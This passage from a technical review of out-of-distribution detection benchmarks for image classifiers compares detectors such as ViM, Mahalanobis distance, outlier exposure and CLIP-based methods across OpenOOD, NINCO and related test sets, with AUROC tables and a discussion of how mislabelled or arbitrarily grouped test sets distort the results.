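For the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution sets into near and far by content. The near sets show particular objects, as CIFAR does, and the far sets show digits, patterns or scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same collection of web pictures, so a detector can't separate them by camera or compression. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them.

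Many detectors have adjustable settings, which Zhang and colleagues choose to maximize AUROC on a validation set whose unfamiliar classes don't occur in the test set. For CIFAR, the unfamiliar validation images are 1,000 pictures from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 pictures from OpenImages-O, the source of one of the far-OOD test sets. Tuning on ImageNet therefore favors settings that work well on far-OOD images, perhaps making detection of near-OOD images worse.

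Each published figure is the average AUROC over the datasets in a group. Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network (ResNet-18) three times for each CIFAR method. The standard deviation of the near score for plain confidence was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet they used a single pretrained ResNet-50, so they could not measure the spread of those figures. In the 2022 version, every figure came from one run.

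### Near and far scores across detectors

These are AUROC figures from version 1.5 for plain confidence and six other detectors. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features vary most.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
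| Plain confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | – | – |

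No detector in the table that leaves training unchanged beats plain confidence by two points or more on near-OOD images. The far-OOD scores vary much more.

ASH, which deletes most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest, had the best result on ImageNet for an unmodified classifier. It scored 78.2% on near-OOD images, closing about 9% of the gap between plain confidence and a perfect score, and 95.7% on far-OOD images, closing 71% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data.

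No detector was best across all datasets and network types. On CIFAR-10, ASH scored 75.3% on near-OOD images and 78.5% on far-OOD images, more than 12 points below plain confidence on both. Distance to the nearest training images in feature space was 2.6 points better than plain confidence on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but 4.9 points worse for ImageNet. ASH performed much worse on transformers than on residual networks, while relative Mahalanobis distance performed better on transformers.

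The highest near score on ImageNet was 82.2%, from ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix, a method that blends each training image with altered copies of itself. With plain confidence as the detector, AugMix raised the score by only 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues think varied training images may lead a network to rely on features that carry meaning, so an unfamiliar image activates it less.

The performance of outlier exposure (OE) depends heavily on the training outliers. In the 2022 version, it had a near AUROC of 76.4% on CIFAR-10, ten points below plain confidence, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.4%. Yang and colleagues had used all of Tiny ImageNet's training images as outliers, some of which show CIFAR classes. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues instead used the 597 ImageNet classes that are neither in Tiny ImageNet nor related to CIFAR. OE's near AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose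 to 94.8%.

Even OE's new near score on CIFAR-100, 88.3%, doesn't by itself establish that OE helped with CIFAR-10 images. The score averages the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet. If OE separated Tiny ImageNet perfectly, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 76.6%, below the 78.5% that *RankOOD* reports for a conventional classifier.

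### The missing remedies for overconfidence at infinity

This comparison leaves out most of the methods that provably prevent overconfidence at infinity. Zhang and colleagues' list of 40 methods does not include CEDA, ACET, CCU, GOOD, ProoD, Laplace approximation, RGPR or SNGP. The test sets contain only real images, not noise or scaled-up inputs, so they couldn't have shown the improvement that these methods guarantee.

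Three related methods were included, one of which is OE. OE has no guarantee at infinity, but CCU and ProoD both build on it and, in their own papers, roughly matched it on real images.

Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which rejects almost any input that is scaled up far enough. It has the lowest score in every column of the table, and on CIFAR-100 it scores 21.6 points below plain confidence on near-OOD images. Good behaviour at infinity evidently does not prevent these low scores.

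LogitNorm is the third. It rescales the vector of logits to a fixed length L during training and use, which caps the confidence. The largest possible lead of one logit over the others, with the others equal, is L·√(K/(K − 1)), so the confidence can't exceed

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−L·√(K/(K − 1)))).

If the norm of the logit vector is at most L, softmax confidence over ten classes can't exceed 0.72 for L = 3 or 0.9998 for L = 10, so the cap can be too high to matter. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reached an AUROC of 92.3% on near-OOD images and 96.7% on far-OOD images, both clearly higher than plain softmax confidence. On ImageNet, it beat plain confidence by 6.3 points on far-OOD images but was 1.4 points worse on near-OOD images.

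Deep ensembles have no asymptotic guarantee, but they did best on the CIFAR pairs in the RGPR experiments. The 2022 version of OpenOOD supports that result. An ensemble reached a near-OOD AUROC of 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 82.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.9% and 80.1% for plain confidence.

### How an average hides a flat near score

Many papers report one average over all their test sets. Suppose that there are n near sets and m far sets, and that a new detector changes the near score by a points and the far score by b points on average. The overall average then changes by

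(n·a + m·b) / (n + m).

With one near set and five far sets, a detector that gains six points on far-OOD images and nothing on near ones shows an average gain of five points. OpenOOD has two near and four far sets for CIFAR, and two near and three far sets for ImageNet. Applying the formula to its results gives these changes relative to plain confidence:

| Detector and training set | Near | Far | Average over all sets |
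|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 | −0.1 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| ViM, CIFAR-100 | −5.3 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| ViM, ImageNet | −3.9 | +7.5 | +2.9 |
| Nearest training images, ImageNet | −4.9 | +5.0 | +1.0 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance gains 3.4 points overall but none on near-OOD images. In the other three rows, the average rises even though near-OOD detection gets clearly worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, most datasets in the literature fall into OpenOOD's far group, so the averages in older papers are probably also weighted toward far-OOD detection.

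### Counting blurred dogs as familiar

A detector that rejects blurred photographs of dogs can still do well if all the familiar test images are clean. To catch this failure, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet's classes to the familiar test images. They call this full-spectrum detection.

Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods. For plain confidence, near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. MOS, which sorts classes into groups and compares an image with the classes in each group, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. OpenOOD's online leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ranks detectors separately for the two settings.

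### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

A benchmark also needs test images that are actually OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this for ImageNet in *In or Out?* by looking at 400 random images from each commonly used OOD set. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images that show an ImageNet class |
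|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImages-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping classes. The Places class "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay", and most of the fungi in Species belong to ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Others are accidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

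Supposedly out-of-distribution test images that contain ImageNet objects penalise good classifiers. In one example, a photograph of an empty desert road also shows a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, which counted as an error, while a weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, which counted as correctly rejecting an unfamiliar image.

The errors also limit the score that a perfect detector can reach. Let c be the share of supposedly unfamiliar images that show a familiar class, and suppose that a perfect detector scores them like any other familiar image. It always ranks a familiar image above a truly unfamiliar one, but ranks it above a mislabelled one only half the time, so its AUROC is 1 − c/2. For SSB-hard, where c is 41.6%, the AUROC is 79.2%. The same detector would have an FPR@95 of about 40%, because it would correctly accept 95% of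 the mislabelled images.

SSB-hard is one of the two near sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD 1.5. If OpenOOD's version has about the same share of errors, a perfect detector would average at most about 90% on the near group. Some of the gap between near and far scores on ImageNet may come from faulty labels, since two of the three far sets have almost none.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty images and recomputed FPR@95 for a vision transformer. On Species, it fell by 25.6 points for plain confidence and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Mahalanobis distance therefore improved by about seven points more than plain confidence on both datasets. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were on images that do contain a familiar object.

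### NINCO: 64 classes checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a clean set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose varied and difficult classes, checked every image by hand, and removed any that contained or might contain an ImageNet object. Each image was shown with a transformer's five most likely classes to help them remember ImageNet's thousand classes.

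They computed FPR@95 for each class separately and averaged the results, so every class counts equally. The rates vary widely between classes. The best detector on average used Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's thousand classes come. It still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, 84% of the donuts, which look like bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas.

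A transformer trained to predict the labels of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", identified the fur seals correctly in 92% of cases. The detector therefore fails on an animal that a similar network can recognise when its training labels include that animal.

The ranking on NINCO differs from OpenOOD's. Mahalanobis distance gave the best result on NINCO, but with many other classifiers it often did worse than alternatives. It came last in the OpenOOD table above, on a ResNet-50 without the extra pretraining. Most methods did not consistently beat plain confidence on NINCO, but relative Mahalanobis distance did with nearly all classifiers. So did a score based on relative cosine similarity, which compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class mean and ignores their length.

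An average gain on NINCO can come from its easier classes. With the pretrained transformer, scoring inputs by their largest logit gave a much better average than scoring them by plain confidence, but the two scores performed about equally well on the hardest classes.

ImageNet-OOD is a newer, larger set that follows the same approach. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as having 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes and measuring semantic shift alone.

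### Detectors that do well on NINCO but accept a black picture

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. Each test is a set of simple synthetic images, such as black, white or single-colour pictures, that any detector should reject. A broken or covered camera can produce pictures like these. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

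Detectors that do well on near-OOD images often fail these tests. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. The table gives the share of synthetic images that three detectors accepted on each of three classifiers:

| Classifier | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Plain confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
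| | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Plain confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | Plain confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pretrained ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance also had a good average on NINCO, but it accepted every black, white and grey picture. It rejected nearly all pictures of random single colours, so averaging the four tests would have hidden part of this failure. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests.

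The pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis distance, the best detector on NINCO, passed all the tests in the table, so a detector can do well on both near-OOD inputs and easy images. Two cosine scores also did well on the synthetic images, each failing several tests on only 7 of the 26 classifiers. Müller and Hein later argued that Mahalanobis detectors fail because feature vectors vary too much in length. This result fits their explanation, because a cosine score ignores length.

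Scores from CLIP passed most unit tests without training on ImageNet's labels, but they did clearly worse on NINCO than scores from ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### Adjacent OOD: unseen classes from the same dataset

NINCO's classes still come from different sources than ImageNet's. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* removes that difference in its "adjacent" benchmark by holding out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as unfamiliar and training on the rest. It repeats this with three random splits. The three datasets are photographs of faces with seven expressions, cars of 196 makes and models, and 101 kinds of food.

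OpenOOD (Yang et al., 2022) already included tests that split the classes of MNIST, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet into known and unknown, but the classes in the adjacent benchmark are much more alike.

The paper's main target is detectors trained without labels, which its theory predicts will fail when their training task has nothing to do with the labels. These are the AUROC figures:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
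|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence of a classifier trained on labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Contrastive training without labels, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Contrastive training without labels, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Training to predict image rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
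| CLIPN, a detector based on CLIP, with its "agree to differ" score | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The detectors trained without labels hardly beat chance on faces and cars, though similar methods do well on the usual near and far sets. Contrastive training rewards a network for telling one picture from another, which it can do by recognising the person, so the training does little to teach it facial expressions.

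CLIPN was the best detector on cars and food but worse than chance on faces. The paper attributes this to its pretraining data, in which captions often name a dish or a car's make, while the word "angry" may describe a picture of a fist.

Plain confidence was the best of the listed detectors on faces, but it was hardly usable, with an FPR@95 of 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food. The paper tested no other detector on the classifier trained with labels, so these results don't show whether energy or relative Mahalanobis distance would do better. The images were also only 64 pixels wide, which must make it hard to tell apart two model years of the same car.

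### Scenes instead of objects

Most benchmarks start from an object classifier. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a ResNet-50 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and campsites, and showed it ImageNet's objects. They wanted to imitate a program that labels photographs from social media. Of the 63 papers they reviewed from 2015 to 2021, 87% used CIFAR-10 and only 17% used Places365, nearly always as the unfamiliar set.

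Images from a new dataset may not be unfamiliar to a classifier. For example, a scene classifier that labels an ImageNet picture of an alp as "mountain" hasn't made a mistake that a user would mind. Similarly, a bed in an ImageNet photograph usually stands in a bedroom, so "bedroom" would be a reasonable label. The usual practice would count both images as OOD because they come from a different dataset than the training data.

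They therefore sorted ImageNet's classes by their similarity to the scene classes. One version measures how close two classes are in WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. In another, people decided for each ImageNet class whether it belongs to a known scene, and also labelled classes from SUN397, a second collection of scenes. AUROC depended heavily on the test set:

| Unfamiliar images for the scene classifier | Plain confidence | Largest logit | OODL |
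|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, without 32 shared classes | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet, with the 140 classes closest in WordNet counted as familiar | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet and SUN397, sorted by hand | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

OODL trains a separate model on the classifier's internal features to recognise familiar images. It was nearly perfect on the far test, which used images of house numbers, but the worst of the three detectors on the images sorted by hand. A researcher who tested only on house numbers would have picked the wrong detector for the hand-sorted images.

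Recalcati and colleagues don't fully trust the last row. The scene classifier assigns most dogs to "veterinarian's office", probably because its training pictures of such offices contain many pets. If people have labelled dogs as familiar, high confidence counts as correct even if the predicted scene is wrong, which favours scores based on the classifier's output. They also tested only one classifier. They mention CCU but did not test it, so this benchmark doesn't show how well the fixes for overconfidence at infinity work either.

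### Are the labels "near" and "far" arbitrary?

OpenOOD supports the objection that researchers draw the line between near and far wherever they like. For ImageNet, the 2022 version counted textures, MNIST and SVHN as far, and iNaturalist, OpenImages-O, Species and ImageNet-O as near. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImages-O to the far group. ViM's near AUROC was 79.9% in the 2022 version, more than ten points above plain confidence, and 72.1% in version 1.5, four points below plain confidence.

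The choice of datasets probably explains most of this reversal. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which puts plain confidence at a disadvantage, and Zhang and colleagues excluded it as biased. But the two versions also differ in tuning and code, and both report only single ImageNet runs.

The boundary between near and far varies by field. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, 2025) treats some groups of images from the MIDOG collection as familiar data, other groups from the same collection as near-OOD, and cell images from other collections as far-OOD. For ImageNet, the definition is also circular, because the near sets are defined as the ones detectors do badly on.

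Zhang and colleagues reply that the two groups do differ in difficulty, because the gap between near and far scores on ImageNet is often large, at 9.2 points for plain confidence and 20.6 for ViM. This gap justifies separating easy from hard sets, but it doesn't address the circularity objection.

The CIFAR groups are easier to defend because Zhang and colleagues sorted them by content before measuring anything. The near sets are expected to be harder than the far ones, but sometimes they are not. On CIFAR-100, for example, plain confidence does 2.5 points better on the near sets. Since grouping by content can fail to predict difficulty, it is informative when it does predict it.

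In 2023, Galil and colleagues avoided a fixed line between datasets by ranking individual ImageNet-21K images according to how strongly a given classifier and detector mistake them for familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues object that the hardest group then contains different images for each detector, so the detectors are no longer tested on the same images. The ranking also has the labelling problem that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, with 38.2% of its test images showing an ImageNet class.

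Bitterwolf and colleagues publish a separate result for each of NINCO's 64 classes, so their practice depends less on where the line between near and far falls. An engineer who expects seals in a camera's images can look up the result for that class.

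## Pretrained features and the CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 test

A conventional CIFAR-100 classifier separates CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of about 78%. CCU, ProoD and RGPR changed that by at most three percentage points. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised it to 96% in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by taking networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuning them on CIFAR. Their method does not address distant inputs and offers no guarantee about them.

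### Fine-tuning on the familiar classes

Their main network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from different patches. They adjusted all of its weights to predict CIFAR-100's labels, a step called fine-tuning, without showing it any outliers. They then scored each test image by plain confidence and by Mahalanobis distance in the layer before the logits. They did the same with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, and with residual networks and the MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention or convolutions. These are the AUROC figures:

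| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar: confidence | CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar: confidence | CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller residual network | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| Larger residual network | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 85.3% | 94.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
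| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Vision transformer on top of a residual network | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% |

The best earlier result with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set was about 85%. The transformers reached about 98% or more on the far-OOD tests, house numbers and textures, so the gap between near and far almost closed for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

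Fort and colleagues also did the task themselves, marking which images belonged to CIFAR-10, and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. They did an easier version, with only ten classes to remember, and they don't claim that 96% is the best a person could do. Still, it leaves little room for improvement on such small images.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gains. The larger residual network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain vision transformer, yet its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was five points lower with Mahalanobis distance and eight lower with plain confidence.

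### Adding a few known outliers

Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few labelled CIFAR-10 images. They kept the network's features fixed and trained a linear classifier on top with 110 classes, 100 familiar and 10 unfamiliar. The detection score is the total probability assigned to the familiar classes. With one image per unfamiliar class, there are only 10 outliers and 50,000 familiar training images, so they repeated each outlier 500 times to give every class the same weight.

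| CIFAR-10 images per class | AUROC, features not fine-tuned | AUROC, features fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

These outliers come from the same ten classes that the test uses, so the detector has examples of exactly what it must reject, which it would not have in ordinary outlier exposure. The result is relevant to a team that has already found a new kind of image in its data and wants to catch more of that kind. It is little evidence of how well the detector would handle classes that nobody has anticipated.

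### Why the features separate unseen classes

Fort and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining makes a network less likely to learn the shortcuts that cause feature collapse. To sort images into thousands of categories, a network has to represent many more of their properties, such as the open cargo bed that distinguishes a pickup truck. Fine-tuning then groups the familiar images tightly by class, and images from an unseen class are likely to fall between the groups.

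They illustrate this with two-dimensional projections of the features of sunflowers and turtles, which are in CIFAR-100, and automobiles, which are not. In a small residual network trained from scratch, the groups overlapped and automobiles had low Mahalanobis distances. In the pretrained transformer the groups were distinct, but the distances singled out the automobiles only after fine-tuning. Three classes in two dimensions are weak evidence, but the table of outliers above supports the same conclusion, since fine-tuning on the familiar classes added ten points when only one outlier per class was available.

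The bound on feature-based detectors gives firmer evidence that the features themselves improved. Such a detector's AUROC can be at most 1 − o²/2, where o is the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, so an AUROC of 96.2% requires an overlap of at most about 27%.

The fixes for overconfidence at infinity, such as RGPR's added variance and ProoD's negative weights, change how the output behaves along a ray. They don't improve the features, so they don't give the network a new way to tell a leopard from a cat. Pretraining and fine-tuning don't control what happens when an input is scaled up. The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply to a vision transformer, which isn't piecewise affine because it uses attention and smooth activation functions.

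### Are the unseen classes really unseen?

ImageNet-21K contains labelled photographs of everyday things, including cars, cats and ships. A CIFAR-10 image is "unseen" only in that its class is missing from the fine-tuning labels. If the network learned to recognize cars during pretraining, a high AUROC may depend on that knowledge, and the same method could fail on classes that were absent from pretraining.

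*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studies what it calls PT-OOD images, which lie outside the task's classes but closely resemble the pretraining data in content and style. To create such cases, it uses networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K (the standard thousand classes), a CIFAR task, and held-out ImageNet photographs as outliers.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Fort and colleagues compared their transformer, pretrained with labels, with one pretrained without labels by the DINO method. They stopped training the first one early so that both had an accuracy of about 89% on CIFAR-100. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 93.1% for the network pretrained with labels and 88.8% for the other. With plain confidence, the figures were 88.8% and 81.3%. Labels for the supposedly unseen classes may account for part of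 this gap. The DINO network may still have seen pictures of cars during pretraining, though, so removing the labels doesn't rule out overlap.

The objection is evidently not a full explanation, because seeing a class during pretraining is not enough to make it detectable later. The residual networks had the same pretraining data, cars included, and the smaller one still reached only 82%. Similarly, the best detector accepted nearly all of the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO, although its pretraining labels included "fur seal".

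A more direct test uses classes that the pretraining labels leave out. Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's 64 classes by whether they belong to an ImageNet-21K class. Most detectors did better on the classes that do, but the best detectors in both groups used models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the classes that don't, the transformer accepted 31.7% of the images with Mahalanobis distance and 56.5% with plain confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two groups because they contain 9 and 55 classes and differ in difficulty.

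The cleanest case comes from DNA, where Fort and colleagues could control the pretraining data. The network must recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and reject 60 discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to fill in masked letters in unlabelled sequences, none of them from the 60 test classes, and then fine-tuned it on the ten known ones. AUROC with Mahalanobis distance rose from 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network to 77.5%. Pretraining can thus help with classes absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning, although the architecture changed too and the score is far below the 96% on CIFAR.

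Overlap probably explains some, but not all, of the CIFAR result. Whether it matters depends on the use. An engineer whose camera may photograph any ordinary object benefits from a network that has seen most ordinary objects, but a laboratory that sequences unknown bacteria can't count on its network having seen those bacteria. According to Fort and colleagues, roughly 60% to 80% of the sequences in real bacterial samples can come from unknown classes.

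### Detecting unfamiliar images with words

OpenAI pretrained CLIP on still broader data, 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fort and colleagues gave it only the names of CIFAR-100's classes and measured an AUROC of 69.5% on CIFAR-10 images. When they added the names of CIFAR-10's classes as alternatives, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. On house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

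A user rarely knows the names of future outliers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, survey the methods that try to guess them. MCM, from 2022, doesn't guess. It turns the similarities to the familiar names into probabilities and uses the largest. NegLabel, from 2024, adds thousands of words that are far in meaning from the familiar classes, and its score is

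Σ_familiar exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_all exp(s_k/τ),

where s_k is the image's similarity to the k-th name and τ is a temperature, usually 0.01. Suppose a leopard has a similarity of 0.25 to "cat" and 0.22 to "truck", the only familiar classes. MCM gives it a score of 0.95. If "leopard" is among the added words, with a similarity of 0.29, NegLabel's score is 0.02.

Long word lists also cause errors. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, found familiar ImageNet images that matched an irrelevant word better than their own class, such as a triceratops that matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns. In other cases, no single word matched better than the class, but many weaker matches together lowered the score. An image with a similarity of 0.25 to its class and 0.17 to each of 10,000 added words gets a score of only 0.23. To reduce these errors, they keep a word only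 if it is farther from the average image of every familiar class than that class's own name is. This filter, combined with extra text vectors derived from confidently rejected test images, raised near-OOD AUROC by 5.5 points over earlier methods.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the words' vectors with ones learned from images. They begin with NegLabel's text vectors. Whenever NegLabel scores a test image above 0.95 or below 0.05, they use it to update the familiar or the unfamiliar vectors, and they ignore images in between. The table compares this with MCM, NegLabel and AdaNeg, an earlier method that also adapts during testing, on OpenOOD's near and far sets. The first row repeats the figures for conventional classifiers without CLIP. All values are AUROC:

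| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence, no CLIP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| MCM | 91.9% | 95.5% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.6% | 98.4% | 70.6% | 89.7% | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 94.8% | 99.3% | 84.6% | 95.3% | 76.7% | 96.4% |
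| Hu and colleagues | 95.7% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 85.8% | 97.7% |

Without adaptation, CLIP's advantage is mostly on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, NegLabel scored 12 points higher than plain confidence on the far sets but 10 points lower on the near ones. On ImageNet, it scored about 10 points higher than plain confidence on the far sets and no better on the near ones.

The method of Hu and colleagues also made large gains on the near sets, but it learns from the test images as they arrive, including the unfamiliar ones. A benchmark supplies thousands of unfamiliar images, so the gain could be much smaller for a camera that records a new animal only once a month.

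They explain the improvement by proving that a text vector can't match the best vector for a class if part of the text vector lies outside the space that the image features span. The proof may not apply to their own experiments, because CLIP's vectors have a few hundred dimensions and tens of thousands of test images would normally span all of them. The lower bound on the mismatch would then be zero.

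Other recent CLIP detectors repeat the older pattern. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also updates its vectors during testing. On ImageNet, it raised NegLabel's far-OOD AUROC from 94.9% to 96.5% and its near-OOD AUROC from 75.2% to 75.4%. These detectors also classify only about 67% of familiar ImageNet images correctly, against 76% to 82% for the conventional classifiers in the same comparison.

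*Vision Also You Need* (2026) instead uses a multimodal large language model that can discuss an image over several rounds. It improved on its baselines in near-OOD tests, but these used ImageNet subsets with 10 and 20 classes, so the results may not hold for a thousand. On the full ImageNet task, its far-OOD AUROC was less than 0.3 points higher than the competing method's.

The kind of pretraining matters as well as its size. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) compared vision transformers on NINCO and on simple synthetic images such as single-colour pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K produced the strongest detectors on both, while pretraining with CLIP often gave little or no improvement over training on ImageNet-1K alone.

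### The near sets that remain hard

ImageNet's near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, are still difficult. The adaptive method of Hu and colleagues accepted 52.9% of images from these sets at the usual threshold, against 13.2% from the far sets. Mislabelled images account for part of the near-set figure. If SSB-hard contains as many familiar objects as Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated, a perfect detector would accept about 20% of images on average over the two near sets, and the remaining 30 or so percentage points would be real errors. On CIFAR-100's near sets, the same method accepted 45.7%.

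Unseen classes from within one dataset are a related difficulty, for instance new species in a collection of flower photographs. Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, point out that a detector easily confuses these with unusual images of known classes, because both match every known name poorly. Their score subtracts a measure of how well the image fits the dataset in general:

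(similarity to the best class) − β · (similarity to a general prompt with no class name).

The general prompt is learned from a few familiar images, and β is also chosen using familiar images. Take β = 1, and suppose an odd photograph of a known flower and a photograph of a new species both have a similarity of 0.28 to their best class. If their similarities to the general prompt are 0.20 and 0.25, subtracting these gives scores of 0.08 and 0.03, so the detector can tell them apart. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance for a similar reason. Across 13 datasets and eight ways of fitting the prompt, the largest gain in AUROC was 11.7 points.

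A list of class names no longer shows what is unfamiliar to a model pretrained on web data. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts in seven categories, including recent things, fictional things, culturally specific things and objects seen from odd viewpoints. They counted a concept as recognised if the image's similarity to its name exceeded a threshold, set so that only about 5% of ordinary background images pass it for any of the names.

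No model recognised more than 79.8% of the full set of 30,752 images, or more than 59.6% of a harder subset. Luo and colleagues selected the harder images for their low similarity to the right name under an early CLIP model, so lower scores were expected. Their test measures recognition, and a model that fails to recognise a thing may still reject it correctly. But the results don't show newer models steadily closing the gaps. Between the 2024 and 2025 releases, average recognition on the harder subset rose from 51.4% to 52.4%, but it fell in five of the seven categories.

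## What a guarantee at infinity promises at finite distance

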